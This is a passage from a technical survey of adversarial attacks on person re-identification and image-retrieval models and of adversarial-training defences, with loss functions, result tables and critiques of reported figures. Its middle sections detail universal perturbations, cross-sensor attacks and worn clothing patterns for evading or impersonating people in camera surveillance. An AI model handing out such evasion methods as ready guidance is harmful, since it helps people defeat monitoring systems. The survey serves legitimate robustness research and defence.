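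The method most often picks pixels on the upper body. Wang and colleagues say that it finds the sensitive places, but random noise lowered R@1 only slightly more there than at random positions. R@1 was 79.4% instead of 81.9% with one kind of noise, and 50.7% instead of 51.1% with another. The pattern of the perturbation therefore seems to matter more than its position.

### Transfer to unseen models and datasets

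Wang and colleagues trained generators against AlignedReID and tested them on targets that differed in model, training data, or both. The targets in the first four rows also use the AlignedReID design. DukeMTMC and MSMT17 are two more pedestrian datasets, and LSRO is a DenseNet-121 trained with extra generated images.

| Target model | Generator's data | Target's data | Clean R@1 | Attacked R@1 | Attacked mAP |
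|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignedReID | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 61.5% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| AlignedReID | CUHK03 | Market-1501 | 91.8% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| AlignedReID | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | not given | 17.7% | 14.2% |
| AlignedReID | Market-1501 | MSMT17 | not given | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| PCB | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 88.6% | 31.7% | 22.9% |
| HACNN | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 90.6% | 14.8% | 13.4% |
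| LSRO | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 89.9% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| PCB | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 50.6% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| HACNN | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 48.0% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Mudeep (4,000 pixels changed) | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 32.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |
| LSRO | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 72.0% | 19.4% | 15.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that attacks transferred between datasets work almost as well as attacks with full access. This holds for the first row but not for the others, where the right person often still ranks first for a fifth to a third of queries. The lowest scores are all on CUHK03, where the models were also less accurate before the attack. The models probably separate people by smaller distances there, so a weaker perturbation is enough.

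Perturbations made for a single image can also transfer well between models, so these results don't show that a generator transfers better. At the same budget of 16, ODFA perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 cut a DenseNet-121's R@1 from 90.0% to 10.2% on Market-1501, a larger drop than any of the generator's cross-model results on that dataset. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison.

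### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

Research on attacking re-ID is still limited, according to *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025), and much of the recent work tries to improve transfer. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) makes transfer part of the training. Its method, MTGA, creates practice tasks from different combinations of models and datasets. It updates the attack generator on some tasks, measures how well the updated version attacks others, and uses the result to improve the original generator.

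AP-Attack, by Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, uses CLIP to attack a person's visible attributes one at a time. It starts from a sentence with five gaps, for the clothes on the upper body, the clothes on the lower body, the hairstyle, the shoes and anything the person carries. Five small networks turn CLIP's image features into a vector for each gap. Writing $s_i$ and $s_i'$ for the vectors of attribute $i$ in the clean and perturbed pictures, and $s_i^{n}$ for the least similar vector in the batch, the loss is

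$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\; \|s_i' - s_i^{n}\|_2 - \|s_i' - s_i\|_2 + \alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. A similar term acts on the surrogate re-ID model's own embedding. An attack on the whole embedding might concentrate on a red jacket and leave the shoes and bag unchanged, and another model could still use those to recognise the person. The same five gaps suit every pedestrian, whereas a general classifier would need different attributes for dogs and chairs. Bian and colleagues report a gain of 22.9% over earlier methods in mean drop rate, their measure of lost accuracy, when both the model and the dataset were unfamiliar.

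Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, train a generator that makes a visible patch from pictures of the attacker and the target. The generator needs no new optimisation for a new target. For evasion, the loss is the cosine similarity to the original picture. For impersonation, one loss term pulls the embedding towards the target and another pushes it away from the source.

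Evasion worked much better than impersonation. On Market-1501, the patch lowered mAP from 90% to 0.4% on the model used to train the patch and from 72% to 0.4% on a second model. A random patch lowered the two scores only to 75% and 68%. Patches that had to look natural lowered the second model's mAP only to 43%, and shrinking the ordinary patch to a third of its size raised the first model's mAP to 60%.

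Impersonation succeeded in 54% of cases on a ResNet-50 and 27% on FaceNet, a face recognition model. A case counted as a success if the patched picture's similarity to the target exceeded a threshold, even if the picture resembled the attacker more. On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, but the similarity to the attacker was still 0.69. A search that included both people would therefore usually rank the attacker's pictures above the target's.

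Claudel and colleagues also tested evasion on DukeMTMC-reID, the re-ID version of DukeMTMC. Duke University took DukeMTMC offline in 2019 after finding that filming people on its campus and releasing the footage had gone beyond what its ethics board had approved. Copies remained in circulation, and many re-ID attack papers published since then report results on them.

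## Re-identification attacks across datasets, sensors and the physical world

An attacker computes a perturbation on one re-ID model, but the model in use may have a different architecture. It may also have been trained on people filmed by other cameras and from other angles, and therefore rely on different features. Its input images may have a different resolution or come from an infrared camera. Even without an attack, re-ID models struggle with unfamiliar resolutions and lighting, as Huang, Fu and Zha (2021) point out in *Attack-Guided Perceptual Data Generation for Real-world Re-Identification*.

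Published tests only partly separate these differences. A cross-model test changes the network but keeps the dataset. A cross-dataset test usually keeps the network's design but changes both the attacked images and the target model's training data, so it can't show which change weakened the attack.

### One smooth pattern for every pedestrian

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, looked for a universal perturbation $u$ that spoils the ranking for any query, including on networks the attacker hasn't seen. For each training picture $q$, they minimise

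$$\widehat{\mathrm{AP}}(q+u) + \lambda\,\|\nabla(q+u)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|u\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term approximates average precision, which, like the rank, has no useful gradient. The approximation divides the range of distances into bins and splits each gallery picture's count between the two nearest bins. If the bins are 0.1 apart, a picture at distance 0.73 adds 0.7 to the bin at 0.7 and 0.3 to the bin at 0.8. Moving it to 0.74 changes these shares to 0.6 and 0.4, so even a small shift affects the loss.

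In the second term, $\nabla$ stands for the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose four pixels in a row have the same value. Adding +8, −8, +8 and −8 creates three differences of 16, for a penalty of 3 × 16² = 768. Adding +8, +8, −8 and −8 changes each pixel by the same amount but creates only one difference of 16, for a penalty of 256. The term therefore favours coarse patterns, which depend less on how a particular network processes fine detail. Blurring had a similar purpose in the attack on image search with disguised queries.

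Ding and colleagues report the drop rate, the share of the original mAP that the attack removes. A fall from 80% to 20% is a drop rate of 75%. The table shows drop rates on Market-1501 with a budget of 10, for patterns computed on a ResNet-50. The first column of results comes from an attack on the classifier.

| What changes | Classifier loss | Ranking loss | Ranking loss and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
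| Nothing (white-box) | 89.8% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| Dataset | 52.3% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| Network (DenseNet-121) | 38.2% | 40.5% | 88.0% |
| Both | 27.9% | 29.6% | 82.9% |

The ranking loss helps on a new dataset but hardly at all on a new network. Smoothing lowers the drop rate by a few points when the network stays the same, but more than doubles it when the network changes. Ding and colleagues conclude that changing the network is generally harder for the attacker than changing the dataset. Their results without smoothing clearly support this, but with smoothing, changing the network was easier for the attacker on Market-1501 and harder on DukeMTMC.

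The patterns computed with smoothing all have something like a human silhouette in the middle. This follows from the smoothing penalty, which, averaged over the training pictures, equals $\|\nabla(\bar q+u)\|_2^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar q$ is the average picture. The penalty is therefore smallest when the pattern $u$ cancels the outlines of the average pedestrian. Re-ID datasets all crop people in much the same way, upright and centred, which may be one reason the pattern carries over from one dataset to another.

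Patterns computed on ShuffleNet, a small network, can transfer well between datasets but poorly to other networks. Without smoothing, the pattern from another dataset removed 98% of the mAP of a ShuffleNet trained on Market-1501, but at most 18% on the other four networks. Ding and colleagues suggest that ShuffleNet overfits less to its data because it has few parameters, and that its unusual operations make the pattern ineffective on other networks.

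They also added one pattern to every frame of video clips, which removed 98% of the mAP on the network used to compute the pattern and between 47% and 87% on four others. The budget also matters a great deal. In one cross-model test with a budget of 6, even the best setting of the smoothing term removed only 47%.

### Practising on simulated people

An attacker could make a pattern less dependent on one dataset by computing it on several, but labelled pedestrian datasets are few and raise privacy concerns. In *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) use one real dataset and one simulated dataset, PersonX. PersonX has 39,852 pictures of 410 computer-generated pedestrians, with controlled variation in pose, viewpoint, lighting and background.

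Their method, MetaAttack, first groups the embeddings of the clean training pictures into 512 clusters. Write $f'$ for the embedding of a perturbed picture, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_{\mathrm{far}}$ for the centres of the nearest, second-nearest and farthest clusters from the clean embedding. The loss for one picture is

$$L = \big[c_1^{\top}f' - c_2^{\top}f'\big]_+ + \lambda\,\big[\|c_{\mathrm{far}}-f'\|_2 - \|c_1-f'\|_2 + m\big]_+$$

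where $[\cdot]_+$ again replaces negative values with zero. Both parts push the picture out of its own cluster. The first pulls it towards the next cluster and the second, which has ten times the weight, towards the farthest.

The meta-learning lies in how MetaAttack updates the universal pattern $\delta$:

1. Compute the loss on a batch of real pictures and take a trial step to a temporary pattern $\delta'$.
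2. Compute the loss on a batch of simulated pictures with $\delta'$ added.
3. Go back to $\delta$ and update it with the gradients of both losses, $L_{\mathrm{real}}(\delta) + L_{\mathrm{sim}}(\delta')$.

For example, the trial step might lower the loss on real pictures from 1.2 to 0.9 because it suits that dataset's lighting, but leave the loss on simulated pictures at 1.2. The gradient from the simulated pictures then shows how to correct the step so that it works on them too.

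The table shows mAP (%) on datasets the attacker didn't use, with a ResNet-50 as both surrogate and target and a budget of 8. The universal retrieval attack is the image-search attack by Li, Ji and colleagues described earlier.

| Computed on | Tested on | Clean | Deep mis-ranking | Universal retrieval attack | MetaAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | 78.2 | 28.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
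| DukeMTMC | MSMT17 | 42.3 | 11.7 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 66.7 | 36.7 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | 42.3 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

Both universal patterns do much more damage than deep mis-ranking, even though deep mis-ranking generates a separate perturbation for each picture. A universal pattern has to work on thousands of pictures, so it probably can't depend on the details of any one of them, and this may help it work on new datasets.

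The simulated people account for only a small part of the attack's effect. For attacks from DukeMTMC to MSMT17, the same losses without any extra data lowered the mAP from 42.3% to 5.6%. Adding the simulated pictures through ordinary mixing lowered it to 4.6%, and using them in meta-learning lowered it to 3.5%. Meta-learning with a second real dataset reached 4.8%, so simulated pictures were at least as useful as real ones. The attack was weaker on PCB, a model that represents six parts of the body separately. Even with a PCB surrogate, PCB's mAP on DukeMTMC fell only from 68.0% to 26.9%.

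Yang and colleagues examined queries that still retrieved the right person. In some, an object partly hid the pedestrian, a situation rare in the training data. In others, the two cameras recorded colours so differently that a green T-shirt in one picture looked blue in the other. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Person Re Identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (2022), combines the pixel pattern with colour distortions that imitate such differences between cameras.

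### New datasets, new networks and descriptions of clothing

MetaAttack's training includes new people but always uses the same network. Bian and colleagues compared earlier methods with their own AP-Attack, which uses text descriptions of a person's clothes, hair, shoes and bags. They computed all perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on DukeMTMC, with a budget of 8. They used only MetaAttack's pixel pattern, without its colour changes. The table shows average drop rates over three new datasets, over eight new models, and over eight models trained on Market-1501.

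| Attack | New dataset | New model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep mis-ranking | 68.7% | 73.1% | 43.8% |
| Ding and colleagues' universal pattern | 81.9% | 69.4% | 48.1% |
| MetaAttack | 93.5% | 24.6% | 22.3% |
| PDCL-Attack | 88.3% | 70.8% | 49.5% |
| AP-Attack | 89.9% | 89.4% | 72.4% |

MetaAttack is the best of the five on new datasets and by far the worst on new models. A good cross-dataset result is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on an unknown system, which will usually differ in both dataset and model. Ding and colleagues' pattern also does worse here than in their own tests, where it removed 83% of the mAP when both changed. The smaller budget probably explains part of this, and the targets here include vision transformers, which were harder to attack than most of the convolutional networks for all five methods.

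As the last column shows, AP-Attack's reported gain of 22.9% is the difference in percentage points from PDCL-Attack, which learns a text prompt for each class and was designed for ordinary classification.

Most of AP-Attack's gain over attacking the surrogate's embedding alone comes from using CLIP, and only a small part comes from describing each attribute separately. When both the model and the dataset were changed, attacking the surrogate's embedding alone had a drop rate of 40.3%. Adding CLIP's image embedding to the loss raised it to 63.6%, and using one text embedding for the whole person instead raised it to 66.2%. With five separate attributes, the drop rate was 72.4%.

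For this CLIP encoder, Bian and colleagues used a vision transformer that its developers had adapted to re-ID and trained on DukeMTMC, rather than the general public version. AP-Attack therefore learned from two re-ID models while the older methods had one, and attacks on several surrogates usually transfer better. A fairer comparison would give the older methods the second model too. Still, AP-Attack also works on targets unlike this model. It cut R@1 from 96.3% to 14.3% on a re-ID model pretrained without labels, but only from 95.5% to 40.8% on a CLIP-based model like its own, trained on Market-1501.

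### Matching between visible and infrared cameras

Many surveillance systems use ordinary cameras by day and infrared cameras in the dark. To follow a person from one to the other, a re-ID model has to match a colour picture with an infrared one. It can't use colour, so it has to rely on features such as body shape and the outlines of clothes.

A pattern that works on colour pictures may therefore do little in infrared. In 2024, Gong, Zhong and colleagues, in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, looked for one universal pattern $\eta$ that works on queries from either camera. For a visible picture $x$, they minimise

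$$\big[\|f(x+\eta) - C^{\mathrm{other}}_{\mathrm{grey}}\|_2 - \|f(x+\eta) - C^{\mathrm{same}}_{\mathrm{infrared}}\|_2 + \rho\,\big]_+$$

$C^{\mathrm{same}}_{\mathrm{infrared}}$ is the centre of the same person's infrared embeddings, and $C^{\mathrm{other}}_{\mathrm{grey}}$ is the centre of another person's greyscale embeddings. This is a reversed triplet loss with margin $\rho$, like the one in deep mis-ranking, but it compares a visible-light image with infrared and greyscale ones.

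The attack updates the pattern using a batch of visible-light images, then adds the updated pattern to a batch of infrared images and updates it again with a matching loss. Alternating prevents the pattern from fitting one camera first and then losing its effect on that camera as it adapts to the other. The attack also converts about a fifth of the training images to greyscale, since greyscale images lie somewhere between the two types.

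The table shows R@1 on three datasets with a budget of 8. SYSU-MM01 and LLCM pair visible images with near-infrared ones, and RegDB pairs visible images with thermal ones. The combined attack is the colour-and-pixel follow-up to MetaAttack, which Gong and colleagues optimised first for one camera and then for the other.

| Dataset | Query | Clean | Combined attack | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
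| SYSU-MM01 | Visible | 47.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| SYSU-MM01 | Infrared | 54.2% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| RegDB | Visible | 70.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| RegDB | Thermal | 70.5% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| LLCM | Visible | 62.5% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| LLCM | Infrared | 55.0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |

The older method was already strong, so the improvement is small in absolute terms. Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that optimising for both cameras together is better than optimising for one after the other. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have, so the experiments are better evidence. The attack is weaker with a smaller budget. On RegDB, R@1 for visible queries was 9.6% with a budget of 4 and 32.7% with a budget of 2.

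The pattern also transferred between two cross-camera models. A pattern computed on one model lowered the other's mAP on SYSU-MM01 from 53.0% to 3.4%, while a pattern computed directly on the second model lowered it to 1.8%. This isn't transfer to an unseen sensor, because the attacker had images from both kinds of camera while optimising the pattern. Gong and colleagues name unknown sensors as an open problem.

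The attack changes the pictures in software, after the cameras have taken them. The algorithm adds the same pattern to visible-light and infrared pictures, and doesn't require the pattern to be grey. If the pattern's colour channels differ, the attacked infrared picture contains colour, which an infrared camera doesn't record. Wearing such a pattern would be harder, since it would need the right contrast in both visible light and infrared, and a thermal camera mostly records heat.

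Yang et al. (2024), in *Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-Identification*, attack re-identification systems using a loss that exaggerates the differences between visible and infrared features. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, assume the attacker doesn't know which kind of system is in use. Their method is meant to work whether the system matches pictures from one kind of camera, matches between two kinds, or combines pictures from several kinds for each person.

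### A pattern on clothing

People who can't edit a camera's images can still change how they appear in them by choosing what to wear. In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) reported what they describe as the first physical attack on re-ID. The attack uses a visible pattern, resembling a decoration, on the front of a person's clothes.

In the digital attacks above, the attacker alters the query and leaves the gallery clean, but a worn pattern appears in every picture of the person, so an unusual one could make the person easier to find. The pattern therefore has to look different to the model from one camera to the next. Each camera has its own characteristic lighting, colours and angles, and Wang and colleagues optimise the pattern to amplify these differences.

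For evasion, the loss lowers the similarity between pictures of the person from different cameras and keeps pictures from the same camera similar. For impersonation, another term raises the similarity to a chosen target. The optimisation uses many pictures of the person at different distances and angles, with simulated changes in perspective, brightness and sharpness, so that the result doesn't depend on a single view.

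The attacker in this study has the re-ID model's weights and can photograph himself beforehand from the positions of the surveillance cameras, but he doesn't know which pictures an operator will later search with.

Wang and colleagues photographed 30 people with three cameras set up on a university campus. They first added the patterns to the pictures digitally, then had five of these people wear them at 14 positions, roughly 5 to 10 metres from the cameras. In the physical trial, they tested evasion and impersonation on different re-ID models. The table compares R@1 in the digital test, on pictures not used to optimise the patterns, with R@1 for the worn patterns.

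| Goal | R@1 measures | Digital | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (model A) | How often the person still matches themselves | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Impersonation (model B) | How often the person matches the target | 68.7–78.4% | 47.1% |

Both attacks were much less effective in the physical world. Evasion still worked better than impersonation, as in the digital attacks on re-ID, but the models differed, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

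The paper's abstract compares the 27.1% for evasion with 87.9% without a pattern, but the 87.9% comes from the full test on 30 people. At the 14 positions, the system apparently matched the five people correctly every time without the pattern, so the attack did more damage than the abstract suggests. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The results for the individual positions average 25.7% rather than 27.1%, and the paper gives the average fall as 62.2 points in the text but 74.3 in the table. Only the table's figure fits the individual results.

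### From five people to a camera network

The trial used 100 queries at each position, but R@1 at every position is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if each of the five people matched on all of their queries or on none. If so, the 100 queries provide little more information than five would. When one person in five is recognised at a position, the true rate there could be from about 1% to 72%.

Evasion succeeded completely at four positions, but R@1 was 80% at another. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to greater distances and wider angles, which make the pattern harder to see. However, R@1 was only 20% at the position with the widest angle. The test involved five people, so these differences may be due to chance.

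The operator of a deployed network can also search more than once. If each search has a 26% chance of ranking a correct picture first, ten searches with different pictures have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once, assuming the searches are independent. Real searches are less independent, so the true chance is lower, but a person who evades most individual searches can still be found. Operators can also look past the first result. The average mAP at the 14 positions was still 25%, far above that of a random ranking, so many correct pictures must have stayed fairly near the top.

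Other conditions favoured the attacker, who faced only a few cameras and knew both them and the model in advance. Wang and colleagues left attacks on unknown models to later work, and the transfer results in this section suggest that not knowing the model would make a large difference. The models they attacked were much weaker than current ones. On Market-1501, these models ranked the right person first for 75–78% of clean queries, compared with over 95% for the best models that Bian and colleagues attacked. Greater accuracy on clean pictures doesn't make a model robust, though, so the pattern could work better or worse today.

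Later work on physical attacks has moved to other sensors. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) describes patches designed to disrupt matching between visible-light and infrared cameras. Claudel and colleagues' 2026 patches are also visible, but their results reported earlier come from images in standard datasets. Such tests cover many more people than a trial with volunteers, but can't show how a patch looks on moving cloth or in changing light.

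The advPattern trial is good evidence that a worn pattern can disrupt a known model at some positions, because the model matched the same people when they weren't wearing it, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a city's camera network. A convincing test would need dozens of people, recordings from different days, and cameras and re-ID models unknown to the attacker. For comparison, it should also include people wearing an ordinary printed pattern of the same size and people who change their jacket between cameras. Re-ID relies heavily on clothing, so changing clothes may defeat it more reliably than any computed pattern.

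## Training these models to resist attack

Adversarial training uses perturbed inputs as training data. Mądry and colleagues, whose study of PGD appears earlier, describe it for classifiers as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the developer attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. With 32 PGD steps, each update takes 33 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

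A classifier's loss depends on a single image and its label. A captioner's loss is similar, since the log-probability of a reference caption can replace the label loss. Retrieval is harder because the loss also depends on the other images in the batch, as Panum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*. An image of a sparrow can be the match in one triplet and the non-match in another. The worst perturbation moves it away from the other sparrow in the first triplet and towards a crow in the second.

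### How hard examples collapse the embeddings

A direct way to adversarially train a retrieval model is to perturb each triplet to maximize the triplet loss. This often causes collapse, where the model gives all images nearly the same embedding and so can no longer distinguish them.

With a margin of 0.2, for example, the triplet loss is $\max(0,\, d(a,p) - d(a,n) + 0.2)$, where $d$ is distance, $a$ is the anchor (the picture used as the query), $p$ is a match and $n$ is a non-match. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, call $d(a,p) - d(a,n)$ the triplet's hardness.

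| Embeddings | $d(a,p)$ | $d(a,n)$ | Hardness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, no attack | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Spread out, limited attack | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spread out, strong attack | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All at one point, any attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Against the strong attack, the collapsed model has a lower loss than the useful one. Training can also reach collapse gradually. If the model halves all distances, including those after the attack, the hardness drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the loss from 0.6 to 0.4. Against the limited attack, halving the distances raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.15, so the model does better by keeping its embeddings apart. In this example, collapse lowers the loss when the attacked triplets have a hardness above zero.

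### Embedding-shifted and anti-collapse triplets

Zhou and colleagues, who also developed the attacks on product search described earlier, avoid collapse by giving the inner attack a different goal from the outer training loss. Their first defence, the embedding-shifted triplet (EST), moves each picture's embedding as far as possible from where it was:

$$\delta_x = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; d(x+\delta,\, x)$$

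EST perturbs all three pictures in a triplet to move their embeddings as far as possible from their original positions, which is also the goal of the self-metric attack on re-ID. It then trains the model on the perturbed pictures with the ordinary triplet loss. Every ranking attack has to move an embedding, so a model whose embeddings barely move should resist them all.

However, the attack doesn't control the direction of the shift. A non-match may land on the far side of the anchor's group, and the training step then pushes it back through that group. The shift can also make a difficult triplet easy. If the match is at a distance of 0.7 from the anchor and the non-match at 0.6, the loss is 0.3. If the perturbations change these distances to 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to zero and the model learns nothing from a triplet it had got wrong.

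The second defence, the anti-collapse triplet (ACT), leaves the anchor clean and moves the match and the non-match towards each other:

$$(\delta_p, \delta_n) = \arg\min\; \|f(p+\delta_p) - f(n+\delta_n)\|$$

The model then learns to separate them. If the attack succeeds completely, both pictures are at the same distance from the anchor and the loss equals the margin, 0.2. A collapsed model's loss is no lower, so collapse brings no advantage.

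Zhou and colleagues introduce the empirical robustness score to compare the defences. It is the average of ten results from nine attacks, with each result scaled from 0 to 100. The attacks include raising and lowering candidates, the disguised query and the loss from deep mis-ranking. The table shows this score and R@1 on clean pictures. In both training and testing, the budget on the 0–255 scale is 77 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale pictures, and 8 for the other datasets.

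| Dataset | Clean R@1: no defence | EST | ACT | Score: no defence | EST | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 13.3 | 40.5 | 78.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 4.5 | 36.4 | 67.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | 53.9 | 8.5 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| Cars | 62.5 | 30.7 | 43.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| Products | 62.9 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 4.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

ACT is better than EST on every dataset, but it still halves the clean R@1 on birds. Training with FGSM instead of PGD is faster and reduces accuracy less, but it also protects less. On products, ACT with FGSM had a clean R@1 of 53.6 and a score of 40.5.

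Two further experiments support the explanation of EST's weakness. When Zhou and colleagues left the anchor clean in EST, which makes the training direction more reliable, the score on products rose from 31.7 to 47.2. They also penalised the embedding shift directly. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the largest shift an attacker could cause to 0.022, compared with 0.450 for ACT, but the overall score was only 59.0. They suspect that the shift fell partly because the whole embedding space shrank, and when all distances shrink together, a smaller shift can still change the ranking.

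### Setting the hardness directly

ACT needs many PGD steps because it works well only if the two pictures nearly meet. Zhou and Patel instead raise the hardness itself and stop at a chosen level. With $H$ for the hardness of the perturbed triplet and $H_D$ for the target, their method, hardness manipulation, minimises

$$\max(0,\; H_D - H)^2$$

If a triplet has a hardness of −0.3 and the target is −0.1, PGD perturbs the three pictures until the hardness passes −0.1. Ordinary training is the special case where the target equals the triplet's original hardness. Full min-max training has a target of 2, the largest possible hardness for embeddings of length 1.

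They tested constant targets on birds, with eight PGD steps and a margin of 0.2:

| Target hardness | Clean R@1 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| −0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 29.7 |

The model with a target of 0 collapsed, as the example above suggests it might. At that hardness, a useful model has the same loss as a collapsed one, so minimizing the loss does not require keeping the embeddings apart.

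The last row also shows that the robustness score means little without the clean R@1. A model that finds the right bird for fewer than 1% of clean queries scores 29.7, far above the 3.8 of an undefended model. Attacks cannot move its embeddings, so it gets the maximum score on embedding shift, and its rankings are so arbitrary that attacks often fail to put a chosen candidate at the top.

Zhou and Patel prefer a target that changes during training. It is the negative of the previous step's loss, but never lower than $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. The attack is therefore weak while the loss is high and the model is still learning to separate pictures, and it becomes stronger as the loss falls. The loss settled near 0.1, and the results were close to those for a constant target of −0.1. With 32 steps, the moving target gave a clean R@1 of 36.5 and a score of 35.9, compared with 34.7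 and 37.0 for the constant one.

They also add a loss that keeps an anchor's perturbed copy closer to the clean anchor than its match is. This improves resistance to most attacks, but Zhou and Patel observed that it also brings unrelated clean images closer together, an early sign of collapse.

The full method has much better clean accuracy than ACT on cars (60.2 against 43.4), but Zhou and Patel acknowledge that this comes largely from choosing more difficult triplets rather than from hardness manipulation. On birds, they also ran ACT with the same choice of triplets, which makes the comparison fairer. Hardness manipulation with the moving target was then considerably more robust than ACT, with a score of 35.9 against 24.2, for a small loss in clean R@1 (36.5 against 39.4).

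### A stronger attack during training

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, argue that perturbing the anchor, the match and the non-match all at once makes the training attack too weak. Suppose the three pictures lie on a line and the attack has to raise the hardness by 0.4. Moving only the anchor requires a shift of 0.2, away from the match and towards the non-match, while moving all three requires a shift of only 0.1 each. Perturbing all three therefore trains the model on small shifts, but a real attacker may concentrate the whole attack on one picture.

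The CA-TRIDE method perturbs only the anchors in one batch and only the matches and non-matches in the next. This attack is strong enough to collapse the model. Without a safeguard, clean R@1 on birds ended at 7.8% when training perturbed only the anchors, 4.4% when it perturbed only the matches and non-matches, and 0.8% when it alternated between the two.

The safeguard is a measure called collapseness. Like hardness, it subtracts the anchor's distance to non-matches from its distance to matches, but it averages over the batch and gives more weight to pictures near the anchor. A picture at distance $d$ gets the weight $\exp(-\lambda(d-d_{\min}))$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance. With $\lambda = 10$, a picture 0.1 farther than the nearest counts about 37% as much. Pictures near the anchor are the first to get mixed up, so collapseness gives an earlier warning than average hardness.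 The attack on the matches and non-matches stops when collapseness reaches zero.

Tian and colleagues also replace the robustness score. Their resistance score measures how much of the attacker's intended change fails to happen:

$$1 - \frac{\text{result} - \text{start}}{\text{goal} - \text{start}}$$

If an attacker wants to reduce R@1 from 48.3 to 0 but only gets it down to 43.2, the resistance is 43.2/48.3, or 89%. The table compares the three defences on both scores. "Attacked R@1" is R@1 after an attack using the deep mis-ranking loss, which reduces the R@1 of every undefended model to 0.

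| Dataset | Defence | Clean R@1 | Attacked R@1 | Robustness score | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ACT | 27.5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| Birds | Hardness manipulation | 34.9 | 16.7 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Birds | CA-TRIDE | 34.9 | 20.6 | 38.6 | 51.6 |
| Cars | ACT | 43.4 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 41.4 |
| Cars | Hardness manipulation | 60.2 | 36.7 | 46.0 | 52.9 |
| Cars | CA-TRIDE | 60.7 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 57.2 |
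| Products | ACT | 47.5 | 21.6 | 50.8 | 54.9 |
| Products | Hardness manipulation | 46.8 | 39.8 | 61.6 | 77.7 |
| Products | CA-TRIDE | 48.3 | 45.1 | 62.4 | 81.3 |

CA-TRIDE achieves this with 16 PGD steps instead of 32. On birds, training took 470 minutes, compared with 550 for hardness manipulation.

The new score leaves out the disguised-query attack, on which CA-TRIDE does worst. After this attack on birds, the query's cosine similarity to a random target was 0.97, compared with 0.47 for ACT. CA-TRIDE's similarity was high from the start, because birds of different species lie only 0.287 apart on average in its embedding space, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The attack therefore changed very little, but the model's embeddings are also packed closely together. Tian and colleagues object instead that the attack uses cosine similarity while the models learn Euclidean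 distance, which is a weak objection because each determines the other for embeddings of length 1.

The resistance score does not solve the problem of collapsed models either. The collapsed model above had a clean R@1 of 0.8 and happened to reach 1.2 under one attack, so its resistance to that attack would be 150%.

### What a defended ranking still loses

In all these tests, the attacker has the model's weights, so the defences don't depend on keeping the weights secret. However, the tests use a fixed set of attacks, none of which exploits the weaknesses of a particular defence. A stronger attack could lower the scores, as PgA did for the adversarially trained hashing model described earlier.

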